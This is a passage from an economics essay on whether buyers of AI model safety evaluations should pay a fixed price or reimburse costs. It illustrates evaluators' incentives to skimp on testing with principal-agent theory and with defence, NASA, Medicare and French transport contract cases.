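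The result is sensitive to the assumption that finding a flaw is worth $1.1 million to the evaluator. For the evaluator to work all 20 weeks at a fixed price, finding a flaw would have to be worth about $3.7 million to it, or 15 times the contract price. If it were worth less than $500,000, the evaluator would have no reason to test more than it needed to for a believable report. Nobody knows the right figure for a real evaluator. But in this example, halving the evaluator's share of the cost adds about seven weeks of testing whenever the evaluator would have done some testing anyway.

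### Why the buyer can't simply demand more effort

A buyer could write "20 weeks of careful testing" into the contract, but it would need a way to enforce the clause. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the standard analysis. An agent privately chooses how hard to work, and the outcome depends on both that effort and luck. If the buyer could see the effort, it could pay a flat sum for the right amount and penalise anything less. If it sees only the outcome, it has to tie pay to the outcome, so bad luck can reduce the agent's pay.

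Most people and small organisations dislike that risk and want compensation for bearing it. The best available contract is therefore a compromise, and the buyer would still like the agent to work harder. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairer's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. Under the best contract, the repairer works half as hard as they would if the buyer could observe their effort.

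Holmstrom also shows that the more strongly an outcome suggests the agent didn't do the agreed work, the more it should reduce the agent's pay. A clean report is poor evidence of hasty testing, because in the example hardworking evaluators produce one 83% of the time and hasty ones 89%. A buyer that cut the fee after every clean report would mostly be punishing evaluators for testing safe models.

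In Holmstrom's model, any additional information about effort, however imperfect, can leave both sides better off. Computing logs, rough notes and a sample of transcripts would therefore be useful to a buyer even if they don't prove that the evaluator worked for 20 weeks, provided they are easy enough to collect and hard to fake.

However, paying for what such records measure can draw effort away from what they don't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the buyer can measure. In its example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity or creative thinking. Similarly, an evaluator that earned a bonus for each test would have a reason to run many easy tests and spend less time thinking of new ones.

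Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is sometimes best to offer no incentive pay. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not whether the builder was careful or gave helpful advice. If the job is worthless without care, and time spent on one task leaves less for the other, a bonus for speed makes the owner worse off, even if the builder does not mind risk. The argument assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide that work as the client asks.

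Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution is a fixed wage, which differs sharply from a fixed-price contract because a company on a fixed-price contract keeps the money saved by skipping a test, while an employee on a fixed wage does not. In their terms, the fixed-price contract fully rewards one measurable task, spending less, and offers no direct reward for careful searching. A cost share of 0 is closer to what they recommend. They also mention the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, who found that concern for quality helps explain why buyers use cost-plus contracts.

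Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a contractor. They focus on cost cuts that damage quality without breaching the contract. For example, a contractor might hire fewer or cheaper guards. The government can see that the prison has become worse, but it can't prove a breach in court, because no contract can specify every detail of a well-run prison.

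In their model, a contractor puts an amount of effort *e*, measured in dollars, into finding savings. This lowers its costs by *c*(*e*) and reduces the value of the service by *b*(*e*). The contractor keeps the savings and doesn't pay for the damage, so it looks for savings until the last dollar of effort saves exactly one dollar:

*c*′(*e*) = 1

Someone who counted the damage too would stop sooner, when

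*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1

AI evaluation differs from this model in two ways that make the problem worse. Hart and colleagues assume that the buyer can see the drop in quality, but the buyer of an evaluation often can't. They also assume that each cut saves at least as much as the harm it does to the service, which may not hold for an evaluation. In the 20-week example, stopping at 8 weeks saves $120,000 and raises the chance of missing a flaw by 6.3 percentage points. The expected harm exceeds the saving if a missed flaw costs the buyer and the public more than about $1.9 million. A flaw that helped somebody carry out a serious cyberattack could easily cost more than that.

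The model also gives a reason to hire contractors, who have a stronger incentive to innovate than government employees because they can negotiate a higher price when they find a way to improve the service. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is generally cheaper but may be better or worse in quality. An evaluation company might invent a better testing method and also do too little testing.

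### When the plan has to change

Even an entirely honest evaluator may test less under a fixed price if it can't know from the start what 20 weeks of testing would involve. The discussion so far has assumed it can, but the most useful test in week 10 may depend on something strange that happened in week 6.

In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), Bajari and Tadelis developed their theory from the private construction industry. A fixed price gives the builder a strong reason to control costs, but it works well only if the buyer has paid for a detailed design. If the design is incomplete, the two sides have to renegotiate when something changes, which is costly. A cost-plus contract weakens the incentive to save money but makes changes easier, so Bajari and Tadelis expect buyers to prefer it for more complex projects.

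Changing plans can be expensive even in a fairly routine trade. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated that adapting highway paving contracts after work had begun cost between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid. For a $240,000 evaluation, that would be about $18,000 to $34,000. Paving a road is much easier to specify than searching for unknown ways to misuse an AI model, so the percentage could well be higher for evaluations, although nobody seems to have measured it.

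Suppose that in week 6 the model unexpectedly gets into part of a computer system that the evaluator thought was closed. Finding out how would take four more weeks and cost $40,000, the evaluator's whole profit. Under a fixed price, the evaluator can ask for more money, but the buyer then has to judge whether the discovery is as important as the evaluator says, perhaps just before a release date. It is easier for the evaluator to mention the incident in a footnote and carry on with the agreed plan.

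Under a cost-plus contract, the evaluator could start on the new question at once if it stayed within the ceiling and the agreed scope. This flexibility would be valuable for a job like the Hugging Face investigation, which outgrew its original plan. A standard set of tests that the evaluator has already run on several models would need much less flexibility, and a fixed price would rarely hinder the work.

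### Billable hours and unbillable care

When the buyer repays costs, the evaluator has no financial reason to cut anything that appears on an invoice, such as staff time or computing. However, repayment does not ensure that staff work carefully during the hours they bill.

In the example, suppose an inattentive team finds flaws at 40% of the normal rate. After 20 weeks, its detection rate is 55%, the same as a careful team's after 8 weeks. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the full $240,000, and the timesheets correctly record 20 weeks of work. A buyer that switched from a fixed price to cost-plus could therefore get all the hours it wanted without getting a better test.

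An evaluator that stops early under a fixed price gains $120,000. Working carelessly under cost-plus gains it no money and only makes the job easier for its staff. The temptation to be careless is probably weaker, especially among people who chose this work because it interests them. Contract form hardly affects that temptation, since careless hours cost the evaluator as much as careful ones under any of these contracts.

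A fixed price may even encourage care in one respect. An evaluator that wants to find flaws and pays for its own computing has a reason to think before starting another thousand runs. If the buyer reimburses the computing, extra runs cost the evaluator nothing, while thinking hard still takes effort. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) suggests that extra computing can add little. Across 140 valid runs of two AI coding agents, higher reasoning settings used more tokens and produced longer programs, but improved only some measures of performance. For a given agent, higher cost did not consistently mean better quality. An evaluator that relies on agents like these could bill the buyer for higher settings without learning anything new.

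### When a fixed price need not reduce testing

A fixed price is much less risky when the buyer can verify the work. If the contract lists 40 tasks and requires five runs of each, with the logs handed over, the buyer can prove a breach if the evaluator skips runs. An AI company that hosts the model under test can also count the tokens the evaluator uses. A regulator that hires an evaluator usually can't do this unless the AI company cooperates.

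Token counts show only that the model was running. McFadyen and colleagues added a check that ended a run after three or more consecutive answers with the same meaning, to avoid paying for unproductive loops. An evaluator whose contract required it to use a certain number of tokens could leave out such a check and let the loops count toward the total. Buyers can verify testing best when they already know what good work looks like, and least well when the work is open-ended red-teaming.

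An evaluator may also work hard because it cares about the result. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, analyse organisations such as nonprofits and public agencies, whose staff often believe in their mission. When the buyer and the organisation want the same thing, the buyer has less need for strong financial incentives. In the 20-week example, an evaluator that valued finding a flaw at $3.7 million or more would do all the planned testing at a fixed price. Many AI evaluators are nonprofits founded to reduce risks from AI, so some may well value finding a flaw that highly.

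The mission has to match the particular job, though. A research group that worries mainly about losing control of AI systems may accept a routine test of biological knowledge to help pay for its other work. If it stops that test early and spends the $120,000 on research it considers more important, it serves its own mission at the buyer's expense. Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching people by mission can entrench conservatism in an organisation. An evaluator's staff might keep running the kinds of test they have always believed in after those tests have stopped finding much.

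Fear of losing its reputation could also keep an evaluator working. An evaluator that stops at 8 weeks instead of 20 saves $120,000 and raises its chance of missing a serious flaw by 6.3 percentage points. If every missed flaw came to light and buyers always blamed the evaluator, stopping early would be unprofitable only if a lost reputation cost the evaluator more than about $1.9 million. If only one missed flaw in four came to light, the figure would be about $7.6 million. A large consulting firm might have that much to lose, but a new evaluator with a handful of clients probably would not. The threat is weaker still if the companies that choose evaluators mind a missed flaw less than the public does.

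## What happened when defence and space agencies bought uncertain work at a fixed price?

Nobody has measured how contract form affects AI evaluators' effort, so the closest evidence comes from government purchases of aircraft and spacecraft. Developing a new aircraft resembles open-ended testing because neither side knows, when they sign the contract, which problems will turn up or how long they will take to solve. The results are easier to judge than those of an AI evaluation, though. An air force can see whether its new tanker refuels other planes, but the buyer of a report that lists no problems may never learn what the evaluator missed.

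### The C-5A

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the US military increasingly repaid its contractors' development costs. Firms deliberately underbid for development work because the winner was often the only company able to build the finished system and could recover its losses during production. In the mid-1960s, the Department of Defense tried to stop this with "total package procurement", which put development, production and as much support as was practical into one fixed-price contract with guaranteed cost, schedule and performance. The first major system the department bought this way was the C-5A, a very large cargo plane that officials saw as a scaled-up version of an existing one.

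GAO's *C-5A Wing Modification* (1982), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Air Force bought the C-5A. The Air Force's selection board unanimously recommended Boeing, whose design met every requirement. Lockheed's offer was about $300 million cheaper, but Lockheed had just added 600 square feet to the wings, and the board warned of delays and overruns. Lockheed won the contract, which set a target cost of about $1.3 billion and a ceiling of about $1.7 billion for development and the first 58 aircraft. Although it was technically an incentive contract, Lockheed had to bear all costs above the ceiling.

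The Air Force then followed a policy it called "disengagement". It dropped some of its usual controls and refused contract changes that might have made it share responsibility for the design. Lockheed had guaranteed the plane's weight, payload, range and take-off distance, which left it almost no slack, and the plane was too heavy. To save weight, Lockheed made parts of the wings thinner than the contract required. GAO does not describe this as a way to save money. But the thinner wings helped with guarantees the Air Force could check on delivery, while shortening the plane's life, which would take years to show. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that contractors will favour what the buyer measures over what it doesn't in this way.

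The tests that would have exposed the weakness came late. In 1967, Air Force advisers suggested bringing them forward, but Lockheed said its production schedule made this impossible, and the tests began only in 1970. By then the government had committed to buying 81 aircraft. GAO blamed the delay partly on Lockheed's control of the test programme. Air Force officials had no complaints about the quality of the tests once Lockheed ran them. The Air Force later required at least one full lifetime of fatigue testing before any decision to start production.

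In November 1968, an Air Force official told Congress of a projected $2 billion overrun. Lockheed had underestimated the engineering hours and deliberately underbid its subcontract costs, and the Vietnam War and inflation had also raised prices. By 1971, Lockheed was in such financial trouble that it might not have finished the planes. The department agreed to reimburse the company's costs if it accepted a fixed loss of $200 million, and gave up the right to make Lockheed correct defects in planes already delivered. Within four months, two test wings failed. One cracked beyond repair after 15,000 hours, half the intended service life. Replacing the wings on 77 aircraft was expected to cost the government $1.5 billion.

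### The A-12 and the KC-46

In January 1988, the US Navy ordered the A-12, a stealth attack plane, from General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. According to GAO (1991), the Navy agreed to pay all costs up to a target of $4.4 billion and 60% of the next $400 million. The contractors had to pay everything above $4.8 billion. By the end of 1990, the Navy expected the work to cost $7.5 billion, which would have left the contractors with a loss of nearly $2.9 billion. The contractors themselves expected it to cost $5.4 billion, which would have meant a loss of about $760 million.

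One reason for optimism was how the Navy paid. It reimbursed 80% of costs every month and held back the rest until the contractors reached a milestone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* reports a Navy lawyer's view that this encouraged hopeful forecasts, because the monthly payments would have shrunk if either side had predicted an overrun. An AI evaluator paid in instalments could be similarly tempted to tell the buyer that testing was on track.

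In June 1990, the contractors told the Navy that they couldn't absorb the overrun. The government cancelled the contract in January 1991, after spending $2.7 billion. It had received six design and management reviews and about 125 file drawers of data, but no aircraft. The Navy demanded $1.35 billion back for unfinished work, then agreed to wait, partly because repayment might have weakened the contractors enough to endanger other defence programmes. The dispute lasted until 2014, when the contractors agreed to repay less, according to National Security Journal.

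Boeing, by contrast, has kept paying for its overruns on the KC-46, an aerial refuelling tanker. Shephard Media's *More fiscal pain for Boeing on KC-46A Pegasus and other key programmes* values the development contract at $4.9 billion. In January 2026, Boeing reported another $565 million loss on the tanker. Defense One's *Boeing takes $565m hit on KC-46 tanker* (2026) gives a total of roughly $8 billion, while Everstine's *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge* puts the overrun at $9.55 billion. Both figures are far higher than the value of the original development contract.

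Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company was spending more on engineering support and quality to deliver the tankers on time. An evaluator whose fixed-price job runs over might do the opposite. Boeing has to hand over working tankers, and the Air Force would notice if the company stopped work early.

The Air Force may still pay for some of the overrun. It has decided to buy more KC-46s without inviting rival bids, as Defense News' *Boeing reports $565M loss on KC-46 as firm looks forward to repricing* (2026) explains. Ortberg, who called the existing deal "a bad contract for the last decade", wants the new one to make money, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing Records $565 Million Loss on KC-46 Tanker Program* (2026). A buyer that depends on one supplier can hold it to a fixed price once, but the supplier will probably charge more the next time. An AI company that returns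 to the same evaluator for each new model would be in a similar position.

### Starliner's tests

The best evidence on testing comes from NASA's Commercial Crew programme, which pays companies to fly astronauts to the International Space Station in spacecraft the companies own. In 2014, NASA awarded Boeing a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion for its Starliner capsule and SpaceX one worth $2.6 billion for Crew Dragon.

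Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew. It had copied the wrong time from its rocket's computer, so its software treated an essential engine burn as already done. By the time ground controllers intervened, the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the space station. Boeing searched the rest of the code and found a second error, which could have made the service module hit the crew capsule after Starliner discarded the module before re-entry. Controllers sent up a correction before the landing.

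Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, acknowledged that more thorough ground tests would have caught both errors, according to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*. Boeing and the rocket's maker had simulated the launch together, but stopped at the point where the capsule separated from the rocket. If they had continued to the engine burn, about half an hour after lift-off, they would have seen the timer fail. Boeing missed the second error because the real propulsion controller was in New Mexico for a thruster test, so it ran the software test with an emulator, a simulated stand-in, that had the wrong thruster settings.

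Boeing had also never run the software through the whole mission. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* (Weitering, 2020) reports that this surprised members of NASA's safety panel. Mulholland said a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and the engineers had thought it more logical to test the mission in "chunks". He denied that they had taken shortcuts. UPI (2020) quotes him as saying that the decision was "definitely not a matter of cost", and in The Nation Thailand's *Boeing admits it failed to test the Starliner spacecraft adequately* he says cost had never been a key factor in how Boeing tested its systems.

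A joint inquiry by NASA and Boeing produced 61 corrective actions for the two software errors, including better end-to-end tests and more realistic emulators. NASA also criticised its own oversight and decided to place staff with Boeing's software team. NASA's summary of the inquiry lists organisational problems at Boeing but doesn't list cost as a cause.

Mulholland's denial that Boeing had saved money on safety tests is plausible, although he had an obvious interest in making it. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the contract, according to New Space Economy, and a 25-hour computer run would have cost a tiny fraction of that. The fixed price also gave Boeing a strong reason to test, because it would have to pay for much of the damage if the capsule failed. Cost may still have had an indirect effect, because a team with a fixed budget and a launch date has limited laboratory time and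 equipment, and its engineers may come to regard the tests that fit those limits as the sensible ones.

An AI evaluator has less reason to be careful than Boeing did. If it skips a test and misses a flaw, the AI company and the public bear most of the harm. The flaw may also stay hidden, whereas Starliner's timer error showed up soon after launch, in front of the customer. If Boeing could leave such gaps when failure was so expensive and public, an evaluator on a fixed price could easily leave larger ones.

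### What NASA could see

Starliner carried astronauts for the first time in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a while it couldn't move forward to dock. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and its two astronauts came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025. NASA had planned for their trip to last 8 to 14 days. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and published an investigation.

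The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that the investigators identified three root causes, all organisational. NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" early in the programme and knew too little about the spacecraft. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions Boeing had qualified them for. And NASA wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted more risk. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might overheat, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem.

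SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) describes another flaw that went unnoticed for years. Starliner was supposed to be able to leave orbit even after two faults in its propulsion system. The design had lacked this protection since early development, but nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch.

The investigators linked such gaps to the way NASA bought the spacecraft. A passage quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* says that buying a service minimised NASA's traditional oversight and left it with too little data to understand how well Boeing had qualified Starliner. The governing agreements barred NASA's teams from giving feedback during key design phases. Fixed prices often come with limited oversight, because a buyer that doesn't pay by the hour has less reason to ask how the contractor spends its time. But a fixed-price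 contract can still require the contractor to give the buyer access.

*NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 report by NASA's inspector general, found that NASA had limited rights to data from Boeing's flight simulator training but never used them. It therefore didn't fully analyse failures in the simulations. The inspector general thought NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience. A buyer of AI evaluations could make the same mistake if it secured a right to a well-known evaluator's logs but didn't read them because it trusted the evaluator too much.

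The fixed price did not fully protect NASA's budget either. In 2019, NASA OIG questioned $187 million in extra payments to Boeing that were meant to speed up the work. In the 2026 report, it questioned another $127.9 million because NASA had authorised Starliner flights that might never take place.

### Crew Dragon

SpaceX had the same kind of contract, for $1.6 billion less. NASA certified Crew Dragon to carry astronauts in 2020, and SpaceX had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026. Starliner will probably not be certified before 2027. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) notes that SpaceX also had technical problems in the early years, but SpaceX solved them.

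Zimmerman, a space journalist, concludes that the contract model worked and Boeing failed. He thinks NASA should stop buying from poor suppliers, and that closer supervision would punish good companies along with bad ones. The comparison shows that a fixed price need not produce an unsafe spacecraft, and that the choice of supplier can matter more than the contract. But it doesn't rule out an effect from contract form, because nobody knows how much either company would have tested if NASA had repaid its costs.

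Zimmerman's remedy also works only if the buyer can tell good suppliers from bad ones. NASA could, because one capsule reached the station reliably and the other didn't. A buyer with two AI evaluators would mostly see clean reports from both. In the 20-week example, it would need hundreds of evaluations from each to tell a careful evaluator from a hasty one.

### Problems with comparing contract types

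The C-5A, A-12 and KC-46 are famous because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often fixed prices fail. The Pentagon's first annual study of its own purchasing, in 2013, used a larger sample. According to the consulting firm Redstone GCI, it found that no contract type controlled costs better than the others, particularly in development and early production. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that fixed-price contracting was no magic bullet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Releases First Annual Report on Defense Acquisition* (2013).

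Results like these are hard to interpret because buyers don't assign contract types at random. They tend to choose fixed prices for work they understand and repay costs when the work is risky. Fixed-price jobs should then have smaller overruns even if the contract type has no effect. If the Pentagon found little difference despite this advantage, fixed prices may have been doing some harm in development. But officials also consider what price data they have, their experience with the contractor and the type of contract they used last time, according to HSToday, so the bias doesn't always favour fixed prices.

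The same problem affects incentive contracts. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System, 2015* recommends wider use of them, citing data from the previous year's study. A related Pentagon report, summarised by ASMC, a society of military finance staff, found that incentive contracts could control costs well at lower risk, while fixed prices in development could be "risky and counterproductive". But *Contract Type*, published by the defence industry association NDIA, cites a 2009 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which found that contracts with incentive fees generally had less cost growth but concluded that using more of them would not improve results. Both findings could be true if officials were already using incentive fees mainly on jobs that were likely to go well.

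The Pentagon greatly expanded its use of fixed-price incentive contracts. In 2019, they made up almost half of the $65 billion it committed to major weapons programmes. GAO's *Fixed-Price-Incentive Contracts* found that the Pentagon had never assessed whether such contracts improved costs or schedules.

Cost growth is also a misleading measure, because a fixed price moves overruns onto the contractor's accounts. NASA's current Moon landers, which SpaceX and Blue Origin are building at a fixed price, look very successful by this measure. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports that the value of SpaceX's contract has risen by only 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%. Over a similar period, the cost of a launch tower that NASA bought on a cost-plus contract with an award fee grew from $383 million to almost $1.6 billion, according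 to NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*. But the lander figures cover only what NASA agreed to pay, which may be much less than the companies have spent. The price of the KC-46 likewise leaves out Boeing's losses.

Most of these studies measure cost and delay but not how hard the contractor tested its product, which matters most for AI evaluation. The lander audit credits the fixed-price approach with controlling costs, but also finds gaps in the testing and in the analysis of how a crew would survive an accident. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the uncrewed demonstration flights will not follow the principle of "test like you fly", which means testing under the same conditions as the real mission. NASA has more access to the lander companies' work than it had to Boeing's early work on Starliner, so even a fairly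 well-informed buyer can end up with less testing than its auditors would like.

### What a small evaluator would do

Boeing could absorb its losses because it is very large. Its defence business expected to lose nearly $5 billion in 2024, mostly on fixed-price work, according to Defense One's *Boeing's defense unit to eat $1.7 billion in fourth quarter* (2025). Breaking Defense (2026) reports that it took a further loss in mid-2026 on the new Air Force One, for which it must cover all overruns. By the third quarter, the unit was making money again, but just over half of its $492 million operating profit came from selling a research laboratory, according to Xinhua's *Boeing narrows Q3 net loss as revenue rises 4 pct* (2026).

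Few AI evaluators could survive losses that were large relative to their size. If the 20-week example took 40 weeks, the work would cost $400,000 and the evaluator would lose $160,000 on a $240,000 contract. A small nonprofit might not have that much in reserve.

But an evaluator can limit its losses more easily than Boeing can. It can stop after 20 weeks and write an honest report on what it has done so far. Boeing can't deliver an unfinished tanker, so it has to keep spending, and the loss appears in its accounts. Fixed-price AI evaluations may therefore rarely run over budget. A buyer that judged them by the Pentagon's usual measures would see reports delivered on time at the agreed price, and might conclude that the contract was working well.

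### The case for fixed prices, and current US policy

A fixed price still has advantages. It lets the buyer plan its budget and gives the supplier a reason to find cheaper methods. It also reduces paperwork because the buyer doesn't have to check every hour and invoice, which helps a small government office with few contract specialists, or a small evaluator whose accounting system may not be good enough for a cost-plus contract. The case is stronger for mature products. NDIA cites another study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, from 2013, which found that a firm fixed price encourages contractors to invest in cutting costs once a design is stable. In AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent to a stable design is probably a familiar set of standard tests.

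A US executive order of April 30, 2026 made fixed-price contracts the default for federal agencies. According to the order, cost-reimbursement contracts lead to "unpredictable costs, bloated overhead, and weak performance incentives" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price (and Performance-Based) Contracting*, 2026). George Mason University's *Reinforcing Contract Type Discipline in Federal Acquisition* (2026) notes that federal rules have for decades favoured fixed prices for well-defined work, and that the order mainly changes how consistently agencies must apply those rules.

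Besides requiring approval for large exceptions, the order gave agency heads 90 days to review their ten largest non-fixed-price contracts and requires them to report twice a year on their use of such contracts, according to FedScoop. Where practicable, they must try to renegotiate those ten contracts to make more use of fixed prices (Fox Rothschild, *History Doesn't Repeat Itself, but It Often Rhymes*, 2026).

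The order does accept that repaying costs can be appropriate for research and for the development of major systems before production, as Fuentes, Roth and colleagues (2026) note. It is unclear whether an AI evaluation would qualify. Searching a new model for unknown dangers is much like research, but an agency could just as easily classify it as a technical service. A single evaluation would probably be too small to need the agency head's approval. An official who wanted to repay the evaluator's costs would still have to explain why in writing, and could avoid doing so by agreeing a fixed price.

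## Does reimbursing costs protect effort, and what does it cost the buyer?

If the buyer repays an evaluator's costs, the evaluator no longer profits from stopping early. The closest large test of how much this matters came in 1983, when Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, made the opposite change. It had been repaying hospitals for what they spent on patients, and it switched to paying a fixed sum for each case, based on the patient's diagnosis regardless of the treatment or length of stay. A hospital that sent a patient home early now kept the money it saved.

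### What hospitals cut

*Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) compared 14,012 Medicare patients treated for one of five serious conditions in 1981–82 or 1985–86. Average stays fell by 24%, but deaths did not rise. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, though shorter stays would lower that figure anyway because more patients would die elsewhere. Deaths within 30 days, adjusted for how sick patients were on arrival, also fell slightly. Deaths within 180 days hardly changed, at 29.6% before the switch and 29.0% after.

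One measure did get worse. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarises the whole project, which covered 16,758 patients in 300 hospitals. The share of patients who left hospital in an unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22%. Of the patients who left unstable, 16% died within 90 days, compared with 10% of those who left stable. Even if instability caused that entire difference, the extra unstable discharges would have caused only about two more deaths per thousand patients. Progress in medicine could easily hide an effect of that size, and the quality of care was rising at the time for patients with heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, though it did not change significantly for those with pneumonia or hip fractures. Readmissions did not change.

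The whole country switched at once, so the researchers had no control group, and stays might have become shorter without the new payments. After Germany changed how it paid hospitals, average stays fell from 7.8 days to 6.8 between 2004 and 2010, but *Does the implementation of a new payment system for hospital services* found they had been falling about as fast for a decade before. The American decline was much steeper, at 24% in roughly four years, so the payment change probably caused a good part of it.

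With the switch, hospitals stopped earning more for each extra treatment, and some also began to receive less money overall. Cutler (1995), in *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes under Prospective Payment*, separated the effects of these two changes. In hospitals whose average price fell, more of the deaths occurred in hospital or soon after discharge, but the difference had disappeared a year later. The loss of payment for extra treatment led only to more recorded readmissions, which Cutler attributes to changes in hospitals' accounting rather than to sicker patients. Low pay can also take years to do harm. Wu and Shen (2011), in *The Long-term Impact of Medicare Payment Reductions on Patient Outcomes*, studied payment cuts that Congress made in 1997. Heart attack deaths followed similar trends in all hospitals until 2000, then rose in hospitals with large cuts compared with the rest.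 An evaluator with too small a budget may likewise do poor work under any form of contract.

For a buyer of AI evaluations, the Medicare results are partly reassuring. Hospitals cut care by about a quarter and patients were no more likely to die, so many of the days Medicare had been paying for probably did little good. The cuts did some harm at the end of the stay, when hospitals could pass the remaining work to families and nursing homes.

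A hospital has stronger reasons than an evaluator to be careful about what it cuts. Its doctors see their patients every day, and a patient who goes home too soon may come back, whereas an evaluator that stops too soon gets no sign of what it missed. If the evaluator in the 20-week example cut its work by the same 24%, it would stop after about 15 weeks, and the chance that a flaw remained after a clean report would rise from 3% to 5%.

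### Paying by the minute

A later change to Medicare came close to testing time-based pay. Until October 2019, Medicare paid skilled nursing facilities, where many patients recover after a hospital stay, largely according to the minutes of therapy each patient received. It then switched to paying according to the patient's condition. *The role of declining therapy volumes in skilled nursing facility outcomes*, which analysed 3.5 million stays, found that average therapy fell almost immediately from 122 minutes a day to 97.

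Researchers disagree about whether patients needed those minutes. *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization* (Rahman, White and colleagues, 2022) covers about 201,000 patients with hip fractures. After the change, patients received about 13% less therapy, but they were no more likely to return to hospital and could do as much for themselves when they left. The larger study found that patients' chances of going home successfully rose modestly at first and fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, but its statistical model links the lost therapy to worse results. Some of the minutes were probably padding and some were useful, and Medicare could not tell from the bills which were which.

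### The price of weak cost control

French cities allow a more direct comparison of the two contract forms. Each city's transport authority hires one operator to run its buses and trams, and either pays a fixed price or reimburses the operator's costs. *Incentive regulatory policies* (Gagnepain and Ivaldi, 2002) studied 59 of these networks from 1985 to 1993. Cities rarely changed their contracts in that period, and their choice of form depended more on local history than on the operator's performance. The selection problem is therefore smaller here than in the Pentagon's figures.

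"Effort" has a different meaning in this research. It refers to the trouble managers take to reduce costs, for instance by training and supervising drivers. If *e* is that effort, *ψ*(*e*) its burden on managers and *C* the operating cost, an operator on a fixed price does best when

*ψ*′(*e*) = −∂*C*/∂*e*

Under a fixed-price contract, the firm keeps cutting costs until the extra trouble outweighs the extra money saved. Under cost-plus, the city gets the savings and the firm's managers still bear the trouble, so the model predicts that they make no effort to save.

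Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimate that average costs were about 4% lower under a fixed price. Before they adjusted for differences such as network size, average costs were 30% higher in the fixed-price networks. They also assumed the lack of effort under cost-plus rather than measuring it, and used that assumption to interpret the costs.

Their later paper, *Economic Efficiency and Political Capture in Public Service Contracts*, covers 49 networks from 1987 to 2001 and allows for the influence of politics on the choice of contract. Right-wing councils, for example, were more likely to choose a fixed price. The paper estimates that a fixed price reduced operating costs by €2.6 million a year in an average network, and a discussion paper by Gagnepain and Ivaldi puts the saving at 12.1%. But a simpler regression on the same data found no significant effect, so the result depends on the model. Some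 of the extra spending also went to employees as higher wages rather than being wasted. When the researchers gave weight to the gains of workers and owners, the advantage of a fixed price shrank from €3.1 million to €0.9 million.

Neither paper can show whether operators on a fixed price let the service get worse, because the authority itself sets the routes, capacity and quality of service, and passengers can see whether the bus comes. The French results give a rough guide to the cost of weak financial discipline, but they don't show what happens to quality that the buyer can't see.

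### Excess profit and the choice between contracts

A fixed price can make the buyer pay more than necessary, because the buyer doesn't know how cheaply a particular contractor can do the work. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed this problem. Suppose one evaluator needs $200,000 to do the full 20 weeks of testing, while another has reusable software and can do equally good work for $150,000. If the buyer can't tell them apart and wants to make an offer that either would accept, it has to offer $240,000, which includes a normal profit of $40,000 for the first evaluator. The cheaper evaluator then makes $50,000 more than the normal profit without skipping any of the testing. Under cost-plus, the buyer would keep that $50,000, but evaluators would have less reason to build such software.

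In Laffont and Tirole's theory, as Gagnepain and Ivaldi set it out, a contractor with inefficiency *θ* earns an excess profit of

*U*(*θ*) = ∫ *ψ*′(*e*(*u*)) d*u*, taken from *θ* up to the least efficient type

The integral adds up the cost-cutting pressure that the buyer puts on every contractor less efficient than this one. The buyer can pay efficient contractors less if it eases the pressure on inefficient ones, so it does best to offer a menu of contracts and let each contractor choose. The most efficient take a fixed price, the least efficient take cost-plus, and the rest take something in between. Gagnepain and Ivaldi think that even a menu of two contracts would have improved on the cost-plus contracts in French cities.

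Such a menu would work badly for AI evaluation. An evaluator that plans to stop after 8 weeks expects low costs, just as an efficient one does, so both would choose the fixed price. The buyer would have the most efficient and the hastiest evaluators on the same contract, and their reports would look much alike.

### Builders and programmers

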